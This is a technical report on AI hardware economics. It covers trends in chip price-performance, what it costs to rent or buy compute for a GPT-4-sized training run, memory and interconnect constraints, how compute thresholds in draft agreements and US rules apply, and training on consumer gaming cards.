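Estimates of how fast price-performance (peak speed per dollar) improves range from 26% to 49% a year, largely because researchers use different measures of speed and different prices.

| Hardware | Measure of speed | Improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 AI chips weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | TPP | 49% | 1.7 years |
| 26 GPUs used in AI research, released 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 40% | 2.07 years |
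| 470 GPUs of all kinds, released 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Leading AI clusters, 2019–2025 | 16-bit | 32% | 2.5 years |
| GPUs with the best price-performance each month, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 26% | 2.95 years |

The advertised price of GPU time can differ from the price buyers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rate for an H100 in mid-October 2026 at $3.53 an hour, almost 30% above the transaction price of $2.74.

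The price can also cover either a bare chip or a whole cluster. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. xAI's Colossus cost $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per chip, because that price includes the servers and the network. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading clusters rose by a factor of 1.9 a year while their speed rose by a factor of 2.5, so speed per dollar rose by the 32% a year shown in the table.

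The number format also matters. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* charts 32-bit speed, which keeps old and new chips comparable but misses the gains from the shorter formats that developers now train in. Finally, an average across purchases is lower than the figure for the best chip on the market. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times the speed per dollar of the average purchase.

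### What buyers got from 2023 to 2025

The 49% comes from a 2026 study in which Epoch AI tried to measure the whole market. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it added up the TPP of all the chips sold and divided the sum by what buyers spent on them. Chips that sell in large numbers therefore count for more. The prices are for bare modules without servers, in constant 2025 dollars.

On this measure, price-performance rose from 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. (Bit-operations are operations multiplied by their bit width, as in TPP.) The fitted exponential trend is 49% growth a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which doubles price-performance about every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3).

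Nearly all of the improvement came after mid-2024. Before that, speed per dollar grew by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 79% in the last quarter of 2025. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more speed per dollar than those bought in 2024.

The data cover only three years and one change of hardware generation, so they are weak evidence for a long-term rate. The fitted line is also steeper than the change from the first quarter to the last, which works out to about 40% a year.

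Part of the jump comes from the GB300's 4-bit speed, which doesn't help a developer who trains in 16 bits. By TPP, a dollar spent on a GB300 at the end of 2025 bought 2.33 times as much speed as a dollar spent on an H100. At the GB300 price of about $42,000 implied by Epoch AI's figures, a developer who trains in 16 bits gets only about 1.55 times as much speed per dollar.

Epoch AI warns that its prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are close to what each company pays its manufacturing partners, because neither sold its chips directly in this period. This makes their price-performance look better relative to Nvidia's chips, whose prices include Nvidia's margin. Leaving out the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2, which have the highest price-performance in the data, lowers the average for the last quarter of 2025 by only about 6%, although some other Google chips remain in it.

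The 2.46-year doubling comes from an older Epoch AI study, which fitted a trend to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The study counted each model once regardless of sales, and many of the models were never used for AI. It measured 32-bit speed, so it left out most of the gains from circuits built for low-precision matrix arithmetic. Precision doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the doubling time was still about 2.3 years for the 91 GPUs with 16-bit figures.

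The choice of chips probably matters more. For the 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, the doubling time was 2.07 years, which is within the newer study's interval. That is growth of about 40% a year, the same rate as between the newer study's first and last quarters. For projections over several years, 40% looks like a safer assumption than 49%.

### Renting the chips for a run

The simplest way to estimate a run's cost is to multiply its chip-hours by the hourly rent for one chip. The GPT-4-size run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP takes 90 days on 7,800 H100s at 35% utilisation, or 16.9 million chip-hours.

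At a given hourly rate, the rent for a training run depends only on the total chip-hours. About 1,900 H100s working for a year therefore cost the same as a larger cluster that supplies the same chip-hours in less time.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the best source for 2023 prices. It estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million in hardware wear and electricity, and that estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average. Doubling the $40 million suggests a rental cost of roughly $80 million for GPT-4, or about $1.50 an hour for each A100, though the factor of two is an average over many models and may not fit GPT-4 exactly.

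Prices for the H100 since then give a wide range of costs for the same run:

| Price of an H100-hour | Rate | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $29 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $40 million |
| Transaction index, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $46 million |
| Implied rental price, late November 2026 | $2.95 | $50 million |
| Median advertised rate, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | $59 million |
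| Amazon's prepaid blocks, October 2026 | $5.97 | $101 million |

The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The November price comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Amazon's rate comes from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

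The run cost about $50 million in late 2026, some 40% less than in 2023, which is a fall of roughly 12% a year. The cost fell much more slowly than purchase prices improved because rents rose again after October 2025, when the run cost only $29 million at one-year contract rates. The highest price for October 2026 is more than twice the lowest, so an official who estimates the cost of a run from a cloud company's price list could easily be off by that much.

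Renting newer chips doesn't necessarily make a run cheaper. A Blackwell B200 cost $9.52 an hour to rent in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes. Even at the 2,500 TFLOP/s of the GB200's slightly faster GPU, the run would take 6.7 million chip-hours in 16 bits and cost $63 million, more than on H100s. SemiAnalysis likewise found that H100s can be the best value for training. The B200 is cheaper if the developer can do most of the computation in 4 bits, which the H100 doesn't support.

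Contract length affects the price even more than the chip does. In *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), contracts of three to six months brought data-centre builders about $40 million per megawatt-year, while five-year contracts brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis estimates that a megawatt supports about 480 GB300s, which puts the short contracts at about $9.50 per chip-hour and the five-year ones at $2.30 to $4.45. The conversion is approximate because the contracts cover different chips and don't all define a megawatt the same way.

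On those terms, the run would cost about $63 million on GB300s with a short contract, but $15 million to $30 million for a company that had signed for five years. That company would also have to pay for the other four years and nine months. Low hourly prices go mainly to large AI developers, which can make such commitments.

### Buying the hardware

Buying the hardware takes far more money up front. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million, 20 times their figure for the run itself. Most of the difference is hardware that remains useful after the run.

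They count the cost of a run as only the value the hardware loses during it, and they assume hardware loses 28% of its value each year as better chips appear. Under their formula, an H100 that cost $35,000, including its share of the servers and network, loses about $1.29 an hour at first. Over 16.9 million chip-hours, that comes to $22 million, less than half the late-2026 rent.

That assumption did not fit 2026 well. In July, Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found resellers asking $25,000 to $35,000 for a single H100, which sold for about $30,000 in 2023. SemiAnalysis reported that customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. An owner whose chips hold their value loses little to wear but gives up the rent that someone else would have paid. In a tight market, that rent is the better measure of what a run costs.

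The hardware for a fixed 16-bit training run now costs less to buy. The 7,800 H100s needed for the run would have cost about $234 million as bare modules in 2023. The same run needs about 3,090 GB300s, which cost $131 million at the end of 2025.

The rest of the installation adds a great deal to the cost. Across the leading models that Cottier and colleagues studied, chips made up an average of 44% of the cost of hardware wear and electricity, other server parts 29%, the network between servers 17%, and electricity the remaining tenth or so. In October 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of building a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion, or $50 million per megawatt. The 3,090 GB300s would need about 6.4 megawatts, so a site for them would cost about $320 million, or roughly 2.5 times the price of the modules alone.

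Electricity is a small part of the run's cost. Colossus draws about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so the run on H100s would use about 25 gigawatt-hours. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $2 million.

Staff cost much more. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, counting experiments and failed attempts. Researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, including their equity. Each project also used 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. If that ratio still holds, a developer starting from nothing should expect to spend $60 million to $200 million on computing for a $50 million final run. Staff costs are extra, so cheaper chips reduce only part of the total.

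Meanwhile, the largest runs have become more expensive. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training leading models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the most expensive runs would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. A dollar threshold would therefore cover more of the leading runs each year, even as a run of any given size became more likely to fall below it.

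### The price of a cluster at the threshold

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. The bare modules cost $416,000 at Epoch AI's price, and the total would have been $560,000 at Colossus's cost per chip.

If price-performance improves by 49% a year, a cluster of the same speed will cost about $68,000 in mid-2030, in constant dollars. It will cost about $93,000 if the improvement is 40% a year, and about $122,000 at the slower rate of one doubling every 2.46 years. The newer study's 90% interval runs from $40,000 to $107,000. A small company or a well-paid individual could afford the cluster at any of these prices, though in 2025 it cost as much as a house.

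The starting price is arguably too high, because H100s were already poor value by then. At the average price-performance of late 2025, the chips for a cluster of this size cost about $180,000. If price-performance then grew 49% a year, they would cost $68,000 by about the middle of 2028. More people could then reach the draft's limit, so an inspectorate would have more owners to track. The limit itself would not be weakened, because it is set in computing speed and memory.

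A cluster at the American threshold of 10^20 OP/s is still far too expensive for most buyers. Reaching that speed, measured as a TPP of 1.6 billion, took about $2.9 billion of average chips at the start of 2023 and $1.1 billion at the end of 2025. If the order had instead set its threshold at $1 billion of chips, a cluster just under it would have had about 35% of that speed in early 2023 and about 88% at the end of 2025.

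The reporting threshold of 10^20 OP/s doesn't specify a number format, and the choice of format changes the price of reaching it as much as it changes the measured speed. Reaching the threshold takes about $1.7 billion of GB300s in 16 bits, but only about $280 million if the owner has to count 4-bit operations.

### Whether the trend slowed in 2026

SemiAnalysis attributes the almost 40% rise in H100 rents between October 2025 and March 2026 to a surge in demand for running finished models, especially AI agents that work through long tasks. Supply then tightened, with shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced wafers from TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server manufacturers raised their prices by much more than the extra cost of parts, so some data-centre operators postponed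 or abandoned purchases.

SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges some rentals, so it has an interest in an active market, but other evidence also shows rents rising. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports figures from the data firm Silicon Data for May to November 2026. Short-term rents for the B200 rose by 28%, one-year contracts by 22% and two-year contracts by 14%. A dollar of short-term rent therefore bought 22% less speed in November than in May.

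The supply of chips kept growing during the shortage. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, but demand grew faster. When demand exceeds supply, sellers can keep part of the gain from better chips as profit. Nvidia's relatively high margins are one reason the average dollar spent on chips buys less speed than a dollar Google spends on its own.

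The price of using AI does not show how much it costs to train. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) points out that the price of AI models' output plunged in 2026 while chip rents rose. Phillips attributes the fall to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

By the end of November there were signs that rents had peaked. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that SpaceX cut the rent it charges for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11 after Anthropic returned some. The lower price was still above the $9.52 to $10.85 that EconoTimes gives for Blackwell chips that week. Parekh also expects new curbs on Chinese customers to free more chips.

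Price-performance got worse for renters in 2026. It is harder to tell whether it did for buyers, because Epoch AI's series ends in December 2025. The series would also be slow to reflect a price rise, since it uses a single price for each chip except the H100 and H200. A flat year wouldn't be unusual, since price-performance barely improved in the period before Blackwell.

The next jump in price-performance depends on Rubin, which Nvidia had begun shipping by the autumn but had not yet recorded as sales in the quarter ending in July. A Rubin has 2.3 times the TPP of a GB300. If Rubins make up nearly all sales at the end of 2026, they could cost about $67,000 each, in 2025 dollars, and still keep price-performance on the 49% trend. If that takes until the end of 2027, they would have to cost about $45,000, little more than a GB300 did in 2025.

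## Memory and interconnect: why peak speed is not enough

Two clusters with the same peak speed can differ widely in which models they can train. The chips must hold the model and the other data the training software stores, and they must exchange results fast enough to stay busy. In the equation C = N × P × U × T, the memory requirement sets a minimum for N, the number of chips, and slow links reduce U, the utilisation. Cluster definitions therefore usually include a condition on the network, and one also limits memory.

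### What has to fit in memory

During training, memory holds parameters, gradients, optimiser state and activations, and *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM* (2025) gives the total as the sum of the four. Each parameter has a gradient, a number that shows how the error would change if the parameter changed slightly. The optimiser is the rule that uses gradients to update the parameters. The usual one, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its past gradients and one of their squares.

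*ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, made the count that many later papers use. For each parameter, memory holds:

- 2 bytes for a 16-bit working copy of the parameter;
- 2 bytes for its gradient, also in 16 bits;
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit master copy of the parameter;
- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages, in 32 bits each.

That makes 16 bytes per parameter. The finished model needs only the 2-byte copy, so training takes eight times as much memory as storing the finished model, even before counting activations.

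Other counts differ because developers store different things. *MegaTrain* (2026) gives a minimum of 12 bytes per parameter, without the separate master copy. Keeping everything in 16 bits lowers this to 8. Some developers add up gradients in 32 bits for stability, which raises the count. Meta did this for Llama 3, according to *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (2024). A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 560 to 1,400 gigabytes.

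Shorter number formats speed up training more than they reduce its memory use. Moving the working copy of the weights and the gradient from 16 bits to 8 can double a chip's speed, but it only reduces memory from 16 bytes per parameter to 14, because the other 12 bytes hold values that stay in 32 bits.

Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters that Microsoft and Nvidia trained, makes a good worked example because it is dense, meaning that every parameter works on every token. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) counts 20 bytes per parameter, including a 32-bit copy of each gradient:

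530 × 10^9 × 20 bytes = 10.6 terabytes

Activations also take up memory. The software uses them to calculate the gradients, but it can save memory by storing only some of them and recomputing the rest. Recomputing them all adds about a third to the arithmetic. Even with recomputation, the stored activations for a full batch of the 530-billion-parameter model would have taken up about 16.9 terabytes, more than everything else in memory combined. The developers avoided this by processing each batch in small pieces and freeing the activations of one piece before starting the next.

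A faster chip reduces the minimum number of chips needed to hold a model only if it also has more memory. Leaving activations aside, the model's 10.6 terabytes require 133 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. They require the same number of 80-gigabyte A100s, although the H100 is more than three times as fast. The GB300 and Rubin both have 288 gigabytes, so the model needs 37 of either.

The minimum number of GPUs needed just to hold a model's training state has fallen. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) calculated that a 100-billion-parameter model needed 64 GPUs for this, and seven Rubin GPUs could do it now.

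For large runs, though, holding the model in memory usually takes far fewer chips than the arithmetic requires. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which at 16 bytes each would fill the memory of about 135 H800s, but DeepSeek used 2,048. With 135, at the same speed per chip, pre-training would have taken more than two years instead of 54 days. Repeating the run in 54 days on Rubins, in 16-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation, would take about 500 chips, although 38 would be enough to hold the model.

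The floor is not absolute either. *MegaTrain* reports training models of more than 100 billion parameters on a single GPU. The paper calculates that such a model needs at least 1.2 terabytes of memory. A Rubin holds a quarter of that, so most of the data has to stay in the server's ordinary memory and move to the GPU when needed. That memory is plentiful but much slower to reach. A pair of Rubins can read its own high-bandwidth memory at 38.5 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia, while the link to the neighbouring processor carries 1.8.

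Extra memory doesn't make the arithmetic faster. A single H100 at 40% utilisation would need 80 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and a Rubin about 20 in 16-bit arithmetic. One GPU may have enough memory to hold a large model and adjust it a little, but it can't pre-train one in a useful time.

### How chips divide the work

When a model is spread over many chips, the chips have to exchange data constantly. Developers divide the work in three main ways, and large runs combine them.

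In data parallelism, each group of chips has a complete copy of the model and works on different examples. After every batch, the groups average their gradients so all the copies change in the same way.

Tensor parallelism splits a single layer across chips. Each chip stores a slice of the layer's matrices and computes part of the result. Several times in every layer, the chips must combine their parts before the calculation can continue.

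Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a few consecutive layers, which form a stage. Activations pass forward from stage to stage, and gradients pass back. The last chips are idle until the first examples reach them, and they finish the backward pass before the others. If the pipeline has eight stages and the developer splits each batch into 32 equal pieces, the chips are idle for about 18% of the time, even if the links between them add no delay.

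Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 add another kind of traffic, because each token must be sent to the chips that store the parts of the model that will process it. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an engineer's review of Nvidia's newest rack, lists these models among the workloads that gain most from faster links.

### Communication time in a data centre

A small example shows how much the links matter. Take a dense model with 30 billion parameters in 48 layers. At 16 bytes per parameter it needs 480 gigabytes, so a server with eight H100s can hold a complete copy. Suppose that 128 of these servers, with 1,024 chips in all, train on batches of 4 million tokens at 40% of peak speed. The arithmetic for one batch takes

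6 × 30 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^6 / (1,024 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 1.8 seconds

Each server then has 60 gigabytes of gradients (2 bytes per parameter) to average with the others. With the standard method, each of N participants sends and receives 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the data, according to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). An H100 server typically has eight network links of 400 Gbit/s, or 400 gigabytes per second in total, so exchanging the resulting 119 gigabytes takes 0.3 seconds. The other rows below use the speeds from cluster definitions.

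| Network speed per server | Time to exchange gradients | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 Gbit/s | 0.3 seconds | 34% |
| 300 Gbit/s | 3.2 seconds | 14% |
| 100 Gbit/s | 9.5 seconds | 6% |
| 25 Gbit/s | 38 seconds | 2% |

These utilisation figures assume that the chips wait for the exchange to finish. In practice, the software starts sending some gradients while it is still calculating others, which can bring utilisation in the top row back to nearly 40%. This overlap helps less when the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic. At 300 Gbit/s, utilisation could not exceed about 22% even with overlap.

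Model size makes little difference to the comparison, because the arithmetic and the gradients both grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Cluster size matters because twice as many servers finish the arithmetic for the same batch in half the time but take just as long to exchange gradients. Bigger or faster clusters therefore need faster links to reach the same utilisation.

Tensor parallelism requires chips to exchange even more data. If each layer passes on 7,168 numbers per token, and the eight chips in a server combine their partial results four times per layer, each chip has to send about 150 gigabytes per batch. The H100's NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, carries 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, so the transfer would take about 0.3 seconds. Over a 400 Gbit/s network link, it would take 3 seconds, longer than the arithmetic. Engineers therefore usually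 confine tensor parallelism to chips that share the fastest links.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts utilisation in AI training at 20% to 70%, depending on factors such as the size of the model and how developers divide it. Conventional supercomputer workloads reach only 5% to 20%.

### Memory and links have grown more slowly than speed

The same study examined 47 AI chips released since 2010. Their arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, but their memory capacity and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) doubled only about every four. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips follow the same pattern, though they have improved faster:

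| Chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | NVLink (GB/s, both directions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB version) | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 600 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 192 | 8 | 1,800 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 288 | 8 | 1,800 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 3,000 |

From the A100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose almost 13-fold, memory bandwidth more than ninefold, NVLink fivefold and memory capacity only 3.6-fold.

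The gap is wider in shorter number formats. To reach peak speed, an A100 has to perform about 150 operations in 16 bits for every byte it reads from memory. A Rubin needs about 210 in 16 bits and 910 in 8 bits. Large matrix multiplications can reach these ratios because they use each number many times. Other steps in training, such as rescaling a layer's output, do little arithmetic per byte, so memory speed limits them. This is another reason chips achieve a smaller share of their 8-bit peak than of their 16-bit peak.

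Memory and link speeds can also change before a chip reaches customers. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* gave Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second and its NVLink speed as 3.6 terabytes per second. Nvidia's current figures are 13% and 17% lower, but its figure for 4-bit training speed is the same as the article's.

Some recent evidence points the other way. Research listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page in November 2026 found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing speed. The larger figure accounts for memory and communication between chips. But it covers inference, where chips often spend more of their time reading memory than they do in training, so it doesn't show that training has become easier to the same degree.

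### From servers of eight chips to racks of 72

Nvidia has responded to slow links mainly by connecting more chips with fast links. In an H100 server, NVLink connects eight GPUs at full speed, and traffic to other servers normally uses a network about a ninth as fast. In the GB200, GB300 and Rubin generations, NVLink connects up to 72 GPUs in one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips.

A Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so the training state of the 530-billion-parameter model would take up only about half of it. The same training state would fill 17 H100 servers. Developers can therefore use tensor parallelism across many more chips and send less data over the slower network.

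The Rubin rack's 16-bit speed is 288,000 TFLOP/s, or 291 H100-equivalents. That is 18 times the limit of 16 in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who list the older GB200 rack as an example of a covered cluster. About 350 Rubin racks would reach the American threshold of 10^20 OP/s in 16 bits.

Even a small server can now exceed the draft's limit. Nvidia sells a server with four Rubins, the NVL4. If these chips are as fast as those in the rack, their combined 16-bit speed is 16,000 TFLOP/s, just above the limit of 15,824. Two eight-chip H100 servers have four times as many GPUs, but the rule would not cover them because their combined speed is exactly at the limit.

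Rack names don't reliably show how many chips a rack contains. In March 2025, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025) reported that Rubin would come in a far larger system called NVL144. Nvidia had started counting each of the two main pieces of silicon in a package as a GPU. It has since gone back to counting packages and now calls the rack NVL72.

### What the bandwidth conditions catch

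Without a network condition, a rule based on total speed could cover any large collection of chips in one place, including thousands of separate machines that could never work together on one model. Biden's order therefore covered only clusters with links of over 100 Gbit/s. BIS proposed raising this threshold to 300 Gbit/s but gave no reason for the figure in its notice in the Federal Register (2024).

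In the example above, a server limited to either speed would spend most of its time waiting, so a cluster built for conventional training is very likely to exceed both. An H100 normally has its own 400 Gbit/s network link, and a Rubin has about 1,800 Gbit/s in each direction. The condition therefore excludes almost no new AI clusters, and the speed threshold determines which ones an owner must report.

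Fast links are also becoming a weaker sign that a cluster is used for training. Nvidia markets the Rubin rack largely for inference with very large models, where each model is spread over many chips, as in training. A cluster used only to answer users' questions can easily meet the network condition.

BIS's text is unclear about whether the 300 Gbit/s condition applies to each network link or to a server's links combined. Nvidia's standard A100 server had eight links of 200 Gbit/s each, so it falls below 300 Gbit/s if each link is measured separately but far exceeds it if they are added together. This hardly matters for A100s, since a cluster would need more than 300,000 of them to reach the computing-speed threshold.

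A bigger weakness is that a cluster counts only if it meets both the speed and the network conditions. The American chip export controls of October 2022 had the same structure, covering chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and link speed. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with slower links. According to Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, the A800 complied with the controls but could still perform complex AI tasks, and it sold well in China until officials revised the rules a year later. The revision dropped the link test. DeepSeek's experience with the H800, which had less than half the H100's link speed, also suggests that officials overestimated how much slower links would hold developers back.

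Reuel and colleagues say it is still an open question which chip specifications best indicate that hardware is suitable for training, and how much efficiency a developer loses by using many weak chips instead of fewer strong ones.

Under the draft agreement, chips can count as a cluster if they share a location or are connected by fast links, so slower links don't exempt chips in the same building. Scher and colleagues set the bandwidth threshold at 25 Gbit/s because that is faster than internet connections outside data centres, which keeps ordinary people's computers from counting as one cluster. That margin will shrink as home connections improve.

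The draft would also let inspectors limit the bandwidth between chips at monitored sites, to help them tell permitted inference from prohibited training. Such a limit would hinder legitimate users more as large models that need fast links for inference become more common.

Training methods that need less communication make it easier to split one run across several sites. Pilz and colleagues expect companies short of electricity to use these methods more.

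### What the memory condition adds

The draft's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes is the combined memory of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than speed overall, but they added the limit to make it harder to spread a prohibited run over several small clusters. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes can hold the training state of an 80-billion-parameter model, with no room left for activations. DeepSeek-V3 would need more than eight times as much memory.

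With mixture-of-experts models, an inspector can learn something from a cluster's memory that its speed doesn't reveal. The amount of arithmetic needed to train DeepSeek-V3 depends on the 37 billion parameters used for each token, but the memory needed depends on all 671 billion. A limit on speed alone therefore doesn't account for the memory that training requires.

The chip determines which limit a cluster reaches first. The table below shows how many chips it takes to exceed each limit. The H200 is an H100 with more memory.

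| Chip | Memory (GB) | To exceed the speed limit (16-bit) | To exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB version) | 80 | 51 | 17 |
| H100 | 80 | 17 | 17 |
| H200 | 141 | 17 | 10 |
| GB200 | 192 | 7 | 7 |
| GB300 | 288 | 7 | 5 |
| Rubin | 288 | 4 | 5 |

The memory limit makes the biggest difference for the A100, reducing the number of chips an owner can have outside a monitored facility from 50 to 16. Owners of Rubin chips reach the speed limit before the memory limit. If arithmetic speed keeps improving faster than memory, the memory limit will matter less for new chips and mainly restrict older chips and those with unusually large memories.

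A limit in gigabytes has the practical advantage of not depending on a number format. High-bandwidth memory also helps inspectors recognise AI chips, and only two or three companies dominate its production, so Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring those companies' factories too.

However, the draft counts only the memory attached to AI chips, not a server's ordinary memory, which grows with each generation. *Vera Rubin NVL72* lists up to 54 terabytes of ordinary memory per rack, compared with 17 in the GB300 version. If results like *MegaTrain*'s prove practical at scale, the 1,280-gigabyte limit will no longer cap the size of model that a small cluster can train. The speed limit would still apply, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would take years.

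## Consumer and older chips

A threshold in operations per second covers any hardware that reaches it, including consumer chips and older data-centre chips. Gaming cards can train small language models efficiently, but a run the size of GPT-4's would take tens of thousands of them. Older data-centre chips are a more serious source of capacity. A100s probably trained GPT-4, and millions of H100s will reach the usual retirement age in the early 2030s.

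### Gaming and workstation cards

Nvidia's fastest gaming card is the RTX 5090, released in January 2025. The RTX PRO 6000 is a related card for professional workstations. The figures for both come from *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a language model on gaming cards at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

| | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
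| 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 210 | 504 | 989 | 2,500 |
| 8-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 419 | 1,008 | 1,979 | 5,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 32 | 96 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Link to other chips (GB/s, both directions) | 128 | 128 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Power (watts) | 575 | 600 | 700 | About 2,100, with its share of the site |
| Price | About $6,000 | – | $26,000 | About $42,000 |

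The data-centre chip prices are from 2025, and the RTX 5090 price is from November 2026. At that time, the cheapest air-cooled RTX 5090 models cost at least three times the $1,999 list price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices in general had risen by 35% in three months.

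Gaming cards used to be a bargain for AI. At its list price, an RTX 5090 offers 2.8 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as an H100, but at $6,000 it offers slightly less than an H100 and about 40% less than a GB300. It also needs almost four times as much power as an H100 for the same 16-bit speed.

The H100's largest advantage over the RTX 5090 is its links, which are seven times as fast. It is also 4.7 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic and has 2.5 times the memory. Slow links barely slow the training of small models, because each card can hold a large part of the model and needs to exchange little data, but they greatly slow the training of larger models.

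The 30-billion-parameter model from the previous section fits in one server of eight H100s, but its 480 gigabytes of training state would fill most of two eight-card servers of RTX 5090s. Luo and colleagues avoided splitting layers between cards because the links were too slow. A developer in the same position would run the cards as a pipeline, with each card holding a few whole layers.

Matching the speed of 1,024 H100s would take about 4,800 cards, enough for 300 copies of the model with 16 cards each. If each batch has 4 million tokens, each copy gets only about three passages of 4,096 tokens. With so few passages, the cards in a 16-stage pipeline are idle more than 80% of the time. Larger batches would keep the cards busier, but beyond a certain size, increasing the batch adds little to what the model learns from each step. Other ways of dividing the model send more data over the same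 slow links.

### Training runs on consumer cards

The Tsinghua run is the largest of three recent examples. In it, Luo and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, first with 24 RTX 5090s and then with 96. The model performed almost as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) presents training software for the RTX 4090, the top gaming card before the 5090, and estimates how long a somewhat smaller run would take. *Asuka-FM* (2026) describes an image generator trained on a single RTX 4090.

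| Run | Cards | Duration | Utilisation | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asuka-FM*, image generator | 1 RTX 4090 | 149 hours | 51% | 4.5 × 10^19 |
| Schultheis and Alistarh, 1.5 billion parameters (estimate) | 4 RTX 4090s | 5 weeks | 60% | 1.8 × 10^21 |
| Luo and colleagues, 2 billion parameters | 24, then 96 RTX 5090s | 17.6 days | 73%, then 59% | 1.7 × 10^22 |

The Tsinghua run used about 1/1,200 as much compute as GPT-4's training run and 1/30,000 as much as Grok 4's. At their second-phase speed, the 96 cards would take about 36 years to repeat the GPT-4 run. Finishing it in 90 days at 35% utilisation would take 36,800 RTX 5090s or 7,800 H100s. The RTX 5090s alone would draw 21 megawatts, and the links between them would probably keep utilisation well below 35%.

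Utilisation was high in all three cases partly because slow chips are easier to keep busy. Schultheis and Alistarh found that a cheaper gaming card, the RTX 5060 Ti, reached 70% utilisation with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 61% for the RTX 4090. The cheaper card computes about a third as fast but receives data from the rest of the computer just as quickly.

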